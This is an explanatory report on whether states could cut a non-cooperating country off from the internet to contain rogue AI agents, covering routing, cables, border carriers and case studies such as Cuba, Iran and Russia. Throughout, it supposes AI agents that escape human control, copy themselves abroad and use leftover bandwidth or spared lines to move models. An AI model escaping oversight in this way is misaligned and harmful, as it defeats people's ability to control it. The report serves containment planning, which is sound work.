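# Cutting a non-cooperating country off from the global internet to contain rogue AI

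## What does it mean to cut a country off from the internet?

Cutting a country off from the internet means stopping data from passing between computers inside its borders and computers outside them. Governments have done this to their own populations many times (self-imposed shutdowns), usually around protests, elections or wars. Other states could also attempt it from outside, against the government's will (imposed disconnection), as one possible way to contain rogue AI in a country that won't cooperate.

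A haven is a country where rogue AI agents (AI systems that act outside human control, and may copy themselves, earn money or attack other systems) are running on servers and the government will not or cannot act against them. Other governments can send police to shut down servers in their own territory, but short of using force in the haven, they control only the links that lead to it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper for the research institute RAND, considers shutting down the whole internet to counter such a system. Cutting off one haven is a smaller task that relies on much the same technical methods.

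### How a packet crosses the border

The internet has no central switchboard. It consists of separately run networks, and *How Is Russia Connected To The Wider Internet?* (Aben, 2022) put their number at over 70,000. A network, or group of networks, that one organisation runs with one routing policy is called an autonomous system (AS). According to *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)* (Rekhter, Li and Hares, 2006), the technical standard for routing between these systems, an AS presents the others with a consistent picture of the destinations reachable through it, even if it is disorganised internally.

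A server in a small country might be housed at a hosting company that holds the addresses from 192.0.2.0 to 192.0.2.255. Such a block of addresses is called a prefix, and engineers write this one as 192.0.2.0/24. The server sends a packet to a machine abroad. A packet is a small unit of data labelled with its source and destination addresses.

The hosting company's router looks up the destination in its table of routes and passes the packet to a neighbouring network, in this case the national carrier. The hosting company pays the carrier for transit, a service in which one network carries another's traffic to the rest of the internet. The carrier is what *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering* (2021) calls a border AS, a network that belongs to one country and has a neighbour that belongs to another. The packet may leave the carrier by either of two kinds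 of link. The carrier probably buys transit from a large foreign company, perhaps at the far end of an undersea cable. It may also have peering links, over which two networks exchange their own and their customers' traffic directly and, as *All About Peering* (de Vasconcelos Aguiar, 2025) explains, without charging each other. If the destination belongs to a peer or a peer's customer, the packet normally takes the peering link. Otherwise it goes by transit, and a series of foreign networks passes it on until it reaches its destination.

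Networks usually peer at an internet exchange point (IXP), a site where many of them meet to exchange traffic. An exchange does not sell anything close to complete internet connectivity, according to *What is an IXP and what is peering?* by Netnod, a Swedish exchange operator. A network can join an exchange without placing equipment at the site by paying another company to carry its traffic there, so the haven's networks may be members of an exchange that houses none of their machines.

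Ending a peering link is called de-peering, though people often use the word for ending transit as well. A network that loses a peer can still reach that peer's customers through its transit provider, although the path is longer and more expensive. If it loses its only transit provider, it can no longer reach most of the internet.

The reply to the packet can get back only if foreign networks have a route to 192.0.2.0/24. They get one through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP). The hosting company announces its prefix to the carrier. The carrier adds its own number to the list of networks along the path and announces the prefix to its foreign neighbours. Each network that accepts the route can pass it on. Packets bound for the haven travel in the opposite direction to these announcements, along the same paths.

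Rekhter and colleagues note that BGP supports only forwarding by destination address. If every foreign network dropped its route to the haven's prefixes, replies could not get back to the haven. Nearly all ordinary connections would then fail, because loading a page or logging in to a remote machine takes packets in both directions. But packets carrying a one-way message from the haven to an address abroad could still arrive, provided the haven's carrier had a working link to hand them over and nobody filtered them by their source.

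### Announced but unreachable

Network engineers distinguish between a router's control plane, which exchanges and stores routes, and its forwarding plane, which moves packets. A router can have a route to a destination even if packets sent there never arrive. An operator can cause this deliberately by null-routing, which means its routers silently discard traffic for certain prefixes while the route announcements continue.

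Iran's blackouts of 2026 worked this way. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) found that 80–88% of the country's allocated prefixes were still announced, about the normal share. *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that about 98% of the country's routed address space stayed in place in January while traffic fell almost to nothing.

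A foreign carrier that wants to cut off the country can withdraw its route there, but neighbouring networks will then switch to another path wherever one exists. The carrier can instead keep announcing the route and discard the packets. Networks that prefer that route will keep sending traffic along it, because BGP has no message to report the loss. This second method is more thorough, but it is a kind of deceit, since the carrier advertises a path it does not honour. It also affects third countries whose traffic takes that path, though they have not agreed to the cutoff.

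### Four places to cut

The bluntest way to cut a country off is to sever its physical cables. Björksten (2022) notes in *A taxonomy of internet shutdowns*, a guide for the digital rights group Access Now, that nothing passes through a severed cable until somebody repairs it. Severing one takes no skill. During Malawi's elections in May 2019, someone attacked the fibre lines with an axe, according to news reports that the guide cites. The haven's government controls the end of each cable on its own soil, and a neighbour or a state across the sea controls the other end. The companies that own a cable can also switch off the equipment that sends light through it. Satellite links bypass both ends, but the satellite operator can switch them off.

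One step up is the route announcement. Rekhter and colleagues give three ways to take back a route:

- send neighbours a withdrawal message for the prefix;
- replace the old route with a new one;
- close the session with a neighbour, which removes every route the two had exchanged.

The haven's networks can do any of this to themselves. A foreign carrier can close its own sessions with them or refuse their announcements, but it can't make other carriers do the same. The five regional registries that allocate addresses have a weaker form of control. Their cryptographic certificates underpin BGPsec, a security extension that lets networks check whether an announcement is genuine. Vermeer describes how somebody who controlled the certificates could make a target's announcements fail that check. Networks that don't run the check would be unaffected, and in a 2022 survey of a routing-security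 programme, only 15 percent of respondents had even reviewed or tested early versions of BGPsec.

Routing changes also take time to spread. Björksten adds that many routing protocols are designed to work around outages, which makes it awkward to use them to cause one.

The third place to cut a country off is the international gateway, the network or equipment that forwards packets across the country's border. Whoever runs the gateway can discard all traffic by null-routing it, or can filter it. A filter can examine source addresses, ports and domain names as well as destinations, so it catches the one-way messages that a route withdrawal lets through. It can use a block-list, which stops only the listed traffic, or an allow-list, which stops everything except the listed traffic. If a state carrier owns the gateway, the haven government controls it. Foreign states cannot give that carrier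 orders, but they may be able to order the companies on the far side of each link to discard the haven's packets as they arrive.

The last part is the services that programs use once the links are up, chiefly the domain name system (DNS), which turns a name into a numeric address. Most people in the haven use their own internet provider's DNS servers, so the haven's government can compel providers to return false answers. Outside the haven, DNS depends on 13 root servers run by 12 operators, nine of which have their headquarters in the United States. Switching off the root servers would affect the whole world, because they answer queries from everywhere. The registries that list the names under each top-level domain can act more narrowly by deleting the haven's names.

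None of this cuts the links themselves. A program that has stored the numeric addresses it needs can keep using them. Vermeer estimates that even if all the root servers were down, saved copies of DNS records would keep most lookups working for about a day.

### Why a government can cut off its own country more easily

A country shutting off its own internet and outsiders disconnecting it may use the same commands on the same kind of router, and the difficulty is getting someone to enter them.

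According to the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, if a country depends on a state-controlled provider for its links abroad, that provider can remove its entries from the global routing table and drop its foreign connections almost immediately. If many providers have their own foreign links, each has to act, which could take several hours, though they all answer to the same government and courts. Björksten finds that governments order shutdowns on equipment inside their own territory, where they can compel the operator, and almost never on the core infrastructure that many nations share.

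Outsiders have to cut the same links from the foreign end, where each one leads to a different company, under a different government, with a paying customer to lose. Partial agreement achieves less than it seems to, because if nine out of ten foreign carriers leave, routers automatically shift the traffic to the tenth, up to its spare capacity. Aben recorded a small case in March 2022, when many paths to Russia through the operator MegaFon's connection at the London exchange disappeared. Within about an hour, the paths Aben was tracking reappeared through other networks in London and through exchanges in Amsterdam and Frankfurt, with no significant change in which destinations were reachable.

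Outsiders also cannot draw up a full list of a country's links beforehand. BGP shows only the routes in use, so the second-best route becomes visible only after the best one is gone. Meanwhile, a haven government that wants to stay connected will be looking for new suppliers of connectivity.

Most of the detailed measurements of national disconnection come from shutdowns that governments imposed on their own countries. These are likely to overstate what a foreign coalition could do to a haven, because the coalition would not start with control of the country's gateway. But they may also understate it in one respect, because a government that shuts down its own country tends to keep some lines open for ministries and favoured users, and outsiders would have no reason to spare those. Outsiders might well spare other lines, such as those for hospitals or aid agencies, and an agent could try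 to use any line left open.

### Three tests of a disconnection

People use "cut off" to describe anything from an afternoon of slow internet to months without a connection. Three questions make the phrase more precise, and a disconnection can do well on one and badly on another.

The best measure of how much traffic a cut stops is the data that actually crosses the border, compared with the level before the cut. Announced routes are a poor substitute, for the reasons above. Even a large percentage reduction can leave enough capacity to move an AI model. If a country normally exchanges one terabit per second with the world, a cut that stops 99% of it leaves ten gigabits per second. That is close to nothing when shared among millions of people, but a single program using all of it could move a one-terabyte file, which is large enough to hold many AI models, in about 13 minutes.

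How long a disconnection lasts depends partly on the method. A cut cable stays out of service until a crew repairs it, while an operator can reverse a routing change with a few commands. An imposed disconnection also lasts only until one of the participating states or companies gives up, or the country finds another connection. A two-day outage is an emergency for a hospital but may only delay an AI agent that can wait.

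The third question is what the agents can still do. Cutting the border links does not switch off any computer inside the haven, and it need not interrupt domestic traffic. De Vasconcelos Aguiar points out that when a sea cable breaks, a town keeps its local services if its networks exchange traffic locally, but loses them if it relies on a distant transit provider for everything. By the same reasoning, two copies of an agent in different data centres of the haven's capital could keep exchanging files throughout a perfect disconnection, as long as the route between them stayed inside the country. The answer therefore has to cover what the agents do at home, what they can still send or receive across the border, and any copies that left before the cut, which would keep running abroad without contact with the rest.

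## How many cables and carriers connect a likely haven to the world?

The number of links between a country and the rest of the internet depends on whether one counts cables or companies. A cable map shows undersea cables and some of the fibre that crosses land borders. The routing table shows the carriers inside the country and the foreign networks that sell them transit or peer with them. Neither counts satellite links well, because a household dish connects straight to the satellite company's own network and may add nothing to a count of the country's carriers.

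A cable on the map may carry no traffic. Madory (2023) reports in *Cuba and the Geopolitics of Submarine Cables* that the owners of Cuba's first modern cable declared it ready in February 2011, but no sign of traffic on it appeared until January 2013. According to APNIC's *The Internet in North Korea* (2015), routing data show a link between North Korea's only network and China Unicom, but not whether that link is one physical line or several, or how much it can carry.

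### A small country with three ways out

Suppose a haven has three border carriers, A, B and C, which also connect to one another within the country. Two undersea cables run to country P, and a fibre line crosses the land border into country R.

```
Carrier A ---+
             +--- Cable 1 ------- Country P
Carrier B ---+

Carrier C ---+--- Cable 2 ------- Country P
             |
             +--- Land line ----- Country R
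```

A and B both lease capacity on cable 1, and each buys transit from a different foreign company at the far end. C buys transit from one company at the far end of cable 2 and from another across the land border.

The minimum cut is the smallest set of links whose loss leaves no path between the country and the rest of the internet. Here it consists of cable 1, cable 2 and the land line. Cutting only two of them is never enough, because each crosses the border separately and the carriers can pass traffic to one another inside the country, so any remaining line can serve every carrier.

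A and B count as one connection in that physical count, because one break in cable 1 disconnects both. If A's supplier ends its contract, however, B still has its own contract for service over the same cable and can carry A's traffic, so the two count separately in a commercial count. Three breaks in the lines would therefore disconnect the haven, but foreign suppliers would have to end four contracts to do the same. The haven's own government would need to give three orders, one to each carrier. Outside governments would need only two decisions, one by P and one by R, provided each can shut the lines that end on its territory.

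If P agrees but R refuses, the coalition has no minimum cut available, because every set of links that isolates the haven includes the land line, which no coalition member can cut. P's cooperation still removes capacity, but the land line alone might carry enough to move an AI model, and R's carrier could expand it to meet the new demand. If R keeps refusing, the coalition can only draw the boundary around both R and the haven and cut R's links to everyone else, and R may also have a neighbour that refuses to cooperate.

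### Counting companies at the border

The best-known attempt to count these links for every country dates from 2012. After blackouts in Egypt and Syria, people repeatedly asked Renesys, a company that monitored internet routing, how hard it was to disconnect a country. Renesys used the global routing table to count the domestic providers in each country that connected directly to a foreign provider. In *Could an Internet Blackout Happen In Your Country?*, Renesys's chief technology officer, James Cowie, described this count as roughly the number of phone calls, legal writs or attacks needed to cut the country off from the internet.

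| Providers at the border | Risk of disconnection | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | Severe | 61 | Syria, Libya, Ethiopia, Myanmar |
| Fewer than 10 | Significant | 72 | Iran, Egypt, Pakistan |
| 10 to about 40 | Low | 58 | China, India, Mexico |
| More than 40 | Resistant | about 32 | United States, Canada, Netherlands |

In Egypt, an example of the second class, the government needed several days to find and close the last connections. Afghanistan was in the low-risk class despite its poverty, because its networks bought service from various satellite companies and over land from Uzbekistan, Iran and Pakistan, and the government in Kabul could not switch all of these connections off.

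A year later, Cowie (2013), in *Internet Infrastructure*, checked the risk classes against real failures. Renesys identified 428,000 outages in more than 40 billion routing messages, and found that 17 countries had lost at least 90% of their networks at some point since January 2012. Twelve of them were among the 61 countries at severe risk, three were among the 72 at significant risk, and two were in the low-risk group. No country with 40 or more border providers had a national outage. This supports the ranking fairly well, although many of the twelve were small islands, where a single accident can cut every connection.

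The two low-risk countries that failed were Bangladesh and Lebanon, both because of a cable problem. Lebanon had well over the two or three border networks of a fragile country, but maintenance on one cable, IMEWE, took it offline. Both countries are real cases of carriers A and B in the example. Cowie had warned of this in the census, where hidden sharing of cables seemed to become a serious additional risk for countries with fewer than ten providers.

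A more basic limitation for an imposed disconnection is that the census counts only companies on the haven's side of the border. It leaves out their foreign suppliers, and one state monopoly can have dozens of them. The figures are also old, and a country's count can change quickly. Costa Rica went from 6 border networks in January 2011 to 19 in February 2013 after it opened its telecoms market, which moved it up a class.

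### Counting the addresses behind each network

Ten carriers at the border offer little protection if one of them serves nearly everybody. *Quantifying Nations Exposure to Traffic Observation and Selective Tampering*, which Alexander Gamero-Garrido and colleagues at the University of California San Diego presented at the Passive and Active Measurement Conference (PAM) in 2022, weighs each network by the addresses it serves. The measure, called country-level transit influence (CTI), runs from 0 to 1. From a given observation point outside the country, it is

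CTI = sum over prefixes of (prefix's share of the country's addresses) × (1 ÷ steps from the transit network to the prefix's owner)

where the sum covers only the prefixes whose observed route passes through that transit network. The researchers then average over many observation points.

In a country with eight equal blocks of addresses, a network that sells transit directly to the owners of four of them gets a CTI score of 4/8 × 1, or 0.5. A network one step further out that carries traffic to all eight scores 8/8 × 1/2, also 0.5. CTI discounts more distant networks because backup routes are harder to see further from the destination. But foreign suppliers often sit at that second step, behind a national carrier, so a foreign company that carried every packet into such a country would score no more than 0.5. CTI is therefore better at identifying the company a haven's government would contact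 than the one a foreign government would contact.

The team applied the metric to 75 countries, with about a billion internet users between them, that get most of their foreign traffic through paid transit and have little direct peering abroad. In the median country, the leading transit network carried traffic towards 35% of the country's addresses. Only Cuba, Libya, Sierra Leone and the Solomon Islands had a network that scored above 0.75, while Bangladesh, Belarus, Turkey, Chad and North Macedonia had none above 0.2. *A quarter of world's Internet users rely on infrastructure at high risk* (Patringenaru, 2022) reports that Bangladesh had gone from two providers to more than 30 after its government let private companies in.

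The carriers that recur across the rankings matter more for a coalition. The American carrier Lumen was among the five most influential networks in 25 of the 75 countries. Sweden's Telia (since renamed Arelion) and America's Cogent each appeared in 24, and Hurricane Electric, also American, in 18. A few governments could therefore put pressure on suppliers to a large part of the developing world, but they could not count on controlling all of them. In 26 countries, at least one of the top five networks was state-owned. In 36 of the 51 countries where the team could match a cable to a network, the top network belonged to a company that owned or ran an undersea cable.

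Local operators in six countries confirmed 27 of the 30 networks that the study ranked in their countries' top fives, so the rankings look sound. But the routing data are from March 2020, and addresses are a rough measure of traffic, since one address may serve a single idle machine or a whole neighbourhood of phones. The measure also excludes direct links to large cloud and content companies, which could be the most important links for a country full of data centres.

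### Cables that come ashore in the same place

Both counts rest on the assumption that two companies are two paths. Sahoo and Acharya (2026), in *Disjoint in Name Only*, tested how often that is physically true. Among 68 cable systems on twelve intercontinental routes, they found that between 31% and 100% of the cable pairs on each route had landing points within one coastal zone, which they defined as a 25 km radius. Ten of eleven pairs of cables damaged together in 2024 also met this criterion, so it seems to track a real hazard. Among 47 large network operators, 153 pairs had equipment on a single campus in Marseille, which works out to 18 companies.

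If cables 1 and 2 in the example landed at the same station, the physical minimum cut would drop from three to two. This concentration makes a customer's paid backup less reliable, but it would help a coalition that included the country hosting the station. France could reach the equipment of many carriers in Marseille without asking their home governments, although a carrier with sites elsewhere could reroute its traffic.

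In September 2026, accidental damage to both sea links of Isla de la Juventud, an island off Cuba's south coast, stopped all mobile service, limited landlines to local calls, and left the island nearly isolated for more than six days (Rojas, 2026, *ETECSA Reconnects Main Telecom Network to Isla de la Juventud*). Those two links were a minimum cut, the smallest set of links whose loss disconnects a place. Planners would want to identify such cuts in advance. *Robustness Analysis of Australia's Internet Using a Multilayer Network Model* (2026) treats cables that could fail together as one group and tests every possible loss of one or two groups. It is about the closest recent research comes to a minimum-cut search for a whole country, but it depends on maps of long-haul fibre. Providers restrict access to those maps on security grounds, and a haven would have every reason to do so too.

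### North Korea, Cuba and Iran

North Korea has one internet provider, Star Joint Venture, which announces four blocks of 256 addresses. Madory (2025), in *North Korea Downed by Faulty ROA*, traced two of them. The rest of the internet reached one block only through China Unicom and the other only through TransTeleCom, a Russian carrier whose fibre runs along railways. TransTeleCom began serving North Korea in 2017 over the rail bridge between Russia and North Korea. A full cut needs both China and Russia to agree, because if only one did, Star could presumably announce all four blocks through the other.

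An accident in March 2025 showed what can happen when carriers outside a country reject its routes. A faulty certificate made North Korea's route announcements look invalid, and many international carriers began to reject them. Arelion, GTT and Verizon dropped the address block reached through China Unicom, and Cogent followed. Telecom Italia, Hurricane Electric and Orange continued to carry it, and about 100 of the observation points that Madory used still had a route to it. The episode lasted over 16 hours and made the country harder to reach without isolating it. An outage in June 2025 was more complete, with North Korea's Chinese and Russian connections both down for several hours. Researchers quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Hit by Major Internet Outage, Likely Due to Internal Cause* took the loss of both connections as a sign that the fault was inside the country.

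Cuba has more cables but effectively one company. The state monopoly ETECSA had a CTI of 0.96, the highest of the 75 countries, and the Internet Society's *Cuba* profile puts its market share at 97%. Its ALBA-1 cable system has one arm to Venezuela and another to Jamaica. ETECSA built a second system, Arimao, with the French company Orange. It runs to the French territory of Martinique, and elTOQUE's *What Happened to Cuba's Promised Internet-Boosting Cable?* (2025) says it entered service in April 2023. The Cuban government could cut all these links with one order, but outsiders would need Venezuela, Jamaica and France to act together. The Jamaican arm is easy to overlook because ETECSA has used it little, apart from several weeks in 2013 when it bought transit there from Cable & Wireless, but it would become valuable if the other two links failed. The foreign supplier at the Venezuelan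 end in 2013 was the Spanish company Telefónica, so Spain would also be involved if that contract still stands.

Consent can also change quickly. The Venezuelan state operator Cantv owns ALBA-1's Venezuelan end, which for a decade made the cable Cuba's politically safest link. In January 2026 the United States captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CiberCuba's *Could internet access in Cuba change after Maduro's fall?* (2026) reported fears in Havana that American influence over Venezuelan infrastructure might extend to the cable, though traffic was still normal. CiberCuba is hostile to the Cuban government and cites no plan to interfere with the cable.

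Washington has so far limited the number of Cuba's cables by preventing new ones. In 2022 the Justice Department recommended against a branch of the ARCOS cable from Florida to Cuba, and a regional cable programme that the State Department announced in 2026 leaves Cuba out, according to Gomez (2026), in *U.S. Unveils Major Undersea Cable Initiative for Caribbean and Central America*. Preventing new links is much easier than cutting existing ones, but it has to start years before anyone knows there is a rogue AI to contain. Satellite service might have added another path, but Cuba turned down an American offer of free Starlink access in May 2026, and a month later its customs officers were seizing terminals at airports.

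Like Cuba, Iran connects to the world through a few gateways that answer to the government, but it has far better connections abroad. The state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company (TIC) handles the great majority of traffic. The other gateway, IPM, is a research institute that set up the country's first connection in the 1990s and mainly serves universities. The two are technically separate. *From Stealth Blackout to Whitelisting* (Madory, 2026) reports that during the January 2026 blackout, universities regained service through IPM for some hours while TIC stayed shut.

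The foreign carriers are harder to count. Madory names Russia's Rostelecom and the regional operator Gulf Bridge International among the transit suppliers that TIC disconnected on 8 January. An unsigned web page, *Iran's internet has been offline since January 8, 2026* (2026), adds Telecom Italia, GTT and Orange. Whisper Security, a company that sells network data, counts 38 foreign carriers before the blackout and 44 after it. But it also says that losing nine upstream providers was a 33% fall, which implies a starting total of about 27. The company must be mixing two kinds of link, and the number of suppliers could be well below 38.

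Even the lower figure would mean negotiating with companies in many countries. Russia, Turkey, the Gulf states and the home governments of any European and American suppliers would all have to agree. Iran's other land neighbours are Iraq, Armenia, Azerbaijan, Turkmenistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and a new fibre line through any of them could replace some of what it had lost. In October 2012 Iran lost its transit through the Turkish carrier Turkcell Superonline for several hours, and Cowie found no lasting effect, because traffic moved to other suppliers. An Iraqi network that bought transit through Iran lost that connection in the same incident, so cutting off Iran can also hurt its neighbours.

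Some networks that look Iranian are not behind the gateways. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka found that ArvanCloud, a hosting and content-delivery company, seemed to survive the 2026 shutdowns because part of its address space reached the internet through foreign suppliers and never crossed TIC's equipment. Geolocation databases had labelled those addresses Iranian. A coalition that relied on these labels could cut off machines in a third country, or think it had isolated an agent whose servers were never in the haven.

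The UC San Diego team also tested Iran but excluded it because their traces almost never crossed its border on a link they could identify as transit. This seems inconsistent with the transit suppliers just named, probably because of a gap in the tracing. Even a careful count can be uncertain when a country does not want outsiders to map its network.

### Russia and China

The countries easiest to isolate may not be the most likely havens. Rogue agents need computing power, and Cowie reported in 2012 that companies choosing sites for data centres had begun to check the risk of disconnection. Such companies would tend to avoid a country with one cable and one carrier, so a haven with a lot of computing power is more likely to have many links. A small haven could still host enough machines to matter, especially if its government had bought them for its own use.

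Renesys counted more than 40 border providers in Russia, which put the country in the class most resistant to disconnection. No comparable public count has appeared since. Russia's large carriers include Rostelecom, TransTeleCom and MegaFon. During the North Korean incident of 2025, Madory could see three foreign networks carrying traffic to TransTeleCom: PCCW of Hong Kong and the American companies Zayo and Cogent. Cogent had announced in 2022 that it was leaving Russia, so a carrier's announced departure does not prove that its connection is gone. Russia also has land borders with 14 countries and sea cables to Japan. If every neighbour in NATO closed its lines, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Mongolia and China would still have to agree to do the same, and China alone could probably provide enough capacity to keep many data centres online.

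China is the clearest case of a country whose cable and carrier counts diverge. Renesys found between 10 and 39 border providers there, fewer than in Russia, which Cowie thought was perhaps surprising for so large a country. *Delay-Distance Correlation Study for IP Geolocation* (2019) lists the few dominant organisations as China Telecom, China Unicom, China Mobile and the academic network CERNET. *Day in the Life of RIPE Atlas* (2025), which used test devices inside the country, identified no internet exchange points on the paths between Chinese networks. Most of those paths ran through the incumbent's backbone. The Chinese government would therefore need to contact comparatively few organisations to disconnect the country.

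Cutting China off would require many governments to act. China Unicom, one of China's several carriers, exchanged traffic in 2025 with Arelion, GTT, Verizon, Cogent, Telecom Italia, Hurricane Electric and Orange, so Sweden, the United States, Italy and France would all need to act to cut off that carrier alone. The governments at the far ends of China's sea cables would also need to act, as would its 14 land neighbours, including Russia, Pakistan and North Korea. The United States has revoked China Telecom's licence to operate on its territory, but China Telecom remains connected to the world through other countries.

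## Can foreign carriers disconnect a country by refusing its traffic?

Foreign carriers can disconnect a country only if almost all of them refuse its traffic, including traffic that reaches them through another company. In March 2022 two of the world's largest carriers announced they were leaving Russia. They ended some contracts with Russian networks but kept exchanging traffic with others, and Russia stayed online.

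### From ending a contract to rejecting a route

A carrier that ends a transit contract closes its BGP session with the customer and switches off the port that connects them. The customer can also lose IP addresses and hosting that the carrier provided. *Cogent and Lumen curtail operations in Russia* (Madory, 2022) quotes the notice that the American carrier Cogent emailed to its Russian customers on 3 March 2022. Cogent would end service at 5 pm GMT the next day, take back the addresses it had lent, and power off any customer equipment in its buildings. A network that ran its servers on borrowed addresses would have to renumber them before anyone could reach them through another supplier.

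Ending a peering link does less damage than ending transit, since the transit route usually remains. An exchange point can close a member's port, which ends every peering session the member held through it, though the member may have ports at other exchanges. Each of these measures removes a particular link, and only a company at one end of that link, or the exchange in between, can carry it out.

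A carrier can also reject the haven's routes without dealing with the haven. It configures its routers to discard any announcement whose path contains one of the haven's AS numbers. In *Internet Impact Brief*, an assessment for the Internet Society, Campbell and Gahnberg (2022) distinguish core networks, which pass routes on to others, from edge networks such as mobile operators, which mostly don't. An edge network that rejects the haven's routes cuts off only its own users, while a core carrier that rejects them stops passing them on to its customers. They conclude that the haven keeps a path to the internet unless all transit providers filter its routes.

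A carrier can filter out routes with the haven's network numbers anywhere in the path, or only those with one at the end, where the originating network appears. The choice matters a great deal to neighbouring countries. VEON and TransTeleCom, two of the Russian customers that Cogent dropped, also carry traffic for Central Asia and Mongolia. Rejecting every path with a Russian number would hurt those countries too, while rejecting only routes that originate in Russia would mostly spare them.

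### A haven with three suppliers

Suppose the haven's national carrier is AS 64500, and its customer AS 64501 is the hosting company that holds 192.0.2.0/24. (The internet's standards body reserves these AS numbers for examples.) The national carrier buys transit from three foreign companies. AS 64505 and AS 64506 are large carriers that each supply 400 gigabits per second. AS 64507, a smaller carrier in a neutral country, supplies 200 and buys transit from another large carrier, AS 64508. A university abroad buys service from AS 64505.

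| Situation | Path from the university to the hosting company | Capacity at the haven's border |
|---|---|---|
| All three suppliers serve the haven | 64505, 64500, 64501 | 1,000 Gbit/s |
| 64505 and 64506 end their contracts | 64505, 64508, 64507, 64500, 64501 | 200 Gbit/s |
| All large carriers also reject the haven's AS numbers | None | 200 Gbit/s, but only to AS 64507 and networks that still accept the routes |

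When AS 64505 closes its session with the national carrier, its routers delete the direct route and, usually within minutes, switch to the route that AS 64508 has passed on from AS 64507. The university's traffic then takes a longer path, and its connection may be slower. AS 64505 no longer earns anything from the haven, but it still carries packets there because its own customers want to reach the hosting company.

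If the haven needs 500 gigabits per second in the evening and only 200 remain, most people will have a bad connection, although 200 might be enough at four in the morning. The loss would affect an AI agent much less, because even a small share of the remaining capacity is enough to move a model.

Suppose that AS 64505, AS 64506, AS 64508 and every other large carrier discard any announcement that contains 64500 or 64501. AS 64507 still accepts the haven's routes and offers them to AS 64508, which discards them, so they never reach AS 64505. The university can no longer send anything to the hosting company, even though the haven's third link still works. The haven can still exchange traffic with AS 64507, its customers, and any network that peers with it and does not filter. One-way messages could also still get out, unless AS 64508 also filtered packets by source.

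### Cogent, Lumen and the London exchange

Foreign carriers have never deliberately refused a whole country's traffic. The carriers that left Russia tested an earlier step, withdrawing their own service, in a country with more than 40 border providers.

Madory, who analyses routing data for the monitoring company Kentik, saw VEON and TransTeleCom lose Cogent's transit at 17:05 GMT on 4 March, five minutes after the deadline. Three days later, Rostelecom and MegaFon were still using Cogent. In October, Madory (2022) reported in *Internet impacts due to the war in Ukraine* that the cutoff had been less dramatic than the headlines suggested. Cogent had disconnected only a handful of Russian networks, reconnected VEON the following week, and never cut off Rostelecom. By 2025, it was also carrying traffic to TransTeleCom again.

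Lumen was the largest foreign supplier of transit to Russia, and its customers included Rostelecom, TransTeleCom and all three big mobile operators. On 7 March it said it would stop selling new services there. The next day it announced that it had decided to "disconnect the network", citing the risk of action by the Russian state (Krebs on Security, 2022). But it also called its business services in Russia extremely small, and Madory concluded in October that the announcement had "no practical effect".

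A carrier could close its Moscow office, remove its equipment and still keep its Russian customers' traffic if it exchanged that traffic outside Russia. *Russia and the Global Internet* (2022), by the monitoring company ThousandEyes, reports that both carriers connected to the big Russian networks at sites abroad, as they always had. On 7 March, a test from Atlanta travelled through Cogent to Rostelecom in Frankfurt, and another test, from St Petersburg, reached Cogent in Copenhagen through the Russian carrier Rascom.

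ThousandEyes also compared routing tables from 32 observation points on 8 February and 8 March. Cogent appeared as the network next to Rostelecom over 140% more often on the later date, four days after Cogent's deadline. Lumen's count, which was nearly ten times Cogent's in February, fell slightly. Cogent had therefore not left Rostelecom, although route counts do not show whether it was carrying more data.

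Aben found that between 1 February and 19 March, Cogent lost eight Russian neighbours in the routing table and gained none, while Lumen lost seven and gained two. The Swedish carrier Arelion lost 13 and gained six, a larger turnover than at Cogent or Lumen, which had both announced an exit. Some of these changes may have been ordinary business, so a coalition that measured its success by counting lost links could easily overestimate it.

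Suspensions by internet exchange points had even less effect. The London exchange, LINX, suspended MegaFon and Rostelecom on 11 March, reportedly to comply with sanctions against named people and entities (Internet Society, 2022). Trusin, Bertholdo and Santanna (2022), in *The Effect of the Russian-Ukrainian Conflict from the Perspective of Internet eXchanges*, report that both companies barely used LINX and had been planning to leave. LINX kept advertising routes that passed through them, and about a quarter of the paths that Aben tracked through MegaFon's London port continued to use MegaFon. Kolkman (2022), in *Two Months of War*, lists eight smaller Russian networks that lost connections to exchanges between 28 February and 15 March, including the telecoms arm of the pipeline company Transneft.

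Trusin and colleagues compared the routing tables of five exchanges, in Amsterdam, London, Seattle, Australia and São Paulo, between 19 February and 29 April. On average, 10.94% of the Russian networks visible at each exchange had disappeared by the end. The figure for Ukraine was 11.12%, after bombing, power cuts and a cyberattack on its national carrier. But new Russian networks more than replaced the missing ones, and the number of Russian prefixes grew. The comparison leaves out Europe's largest exchange, in Frankfurt, where many Russian networks connect, because its data had gaps.

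### Why Russia stayed connected

If Cogent had disconnected Rostelecom, Rostelecom would still have had several other suppliers, including Vodafone, Telecom Italia's Sparkle, Arelion and Lumen. The large carriers also kept accepting Russian routes from one another, so a Russian network that lost one supplier remained reachable through its others.

No one was trying very hard to isolate the country, either. Cogent and Lumen said they left because of sanctions and security, and according to Kolkman, the G7 governments had declared access to internet infrastructure exempt from sanctions. The episode is therefore good evidence that two large carriers acting on their own cannot disconnect a well-connected country, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if governments ordered every carrier they could reach to refuse its traffic.

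The exit may have slowed Russian connections. Aben found that before the invasion, delays on Rostelecom's and TransTeleCom's networks stayed nearly constant through the day. Afterwards they rose and fell on a daily cycle, a pattern that often accompanies congestion, though Aben was not sure of the cause. Kazakhstan's main consumer network, which depends heavily on Russian carriers, began to show a similar cycle.

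ThousandEyes found that Russian government, bank and energy company sites had become unreachable from abroad, mostly because site owners or their Russian providers were blocking foreign visitors in response to attacks. This blocking made the carriers' cut look far more successful than it was. One large bank's site refused connections from other countries but still served Russians. Rostelecom stopped announcing the routes of the state's online services platform outside Russia on 26 February, a week before Cogent's deadline.

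### Fewer foreign peers and suppliers after 2022

Transit contracts usually run for a year, as Aben pointed out, so part of the effect could have come later. Chatzivasileiou, Kornilakis and colleagues (2024), in *How Russia's Invasion of Ukraine Impacted the Internet Peering*, followed Russian networks at three-month intervals from April 2021 to October 2023. The number of foreign networks that peered with them fell from 3,333 at the start to 2,329 in July 2022, a drop of 30%. The number of foreign suppliers of transit stayed at around 200 until April 2022 and then declined to 157 by October 2023. (The paper also gives a figure of 119 suppliers "remaining", and does not make clear how the two fit together.)

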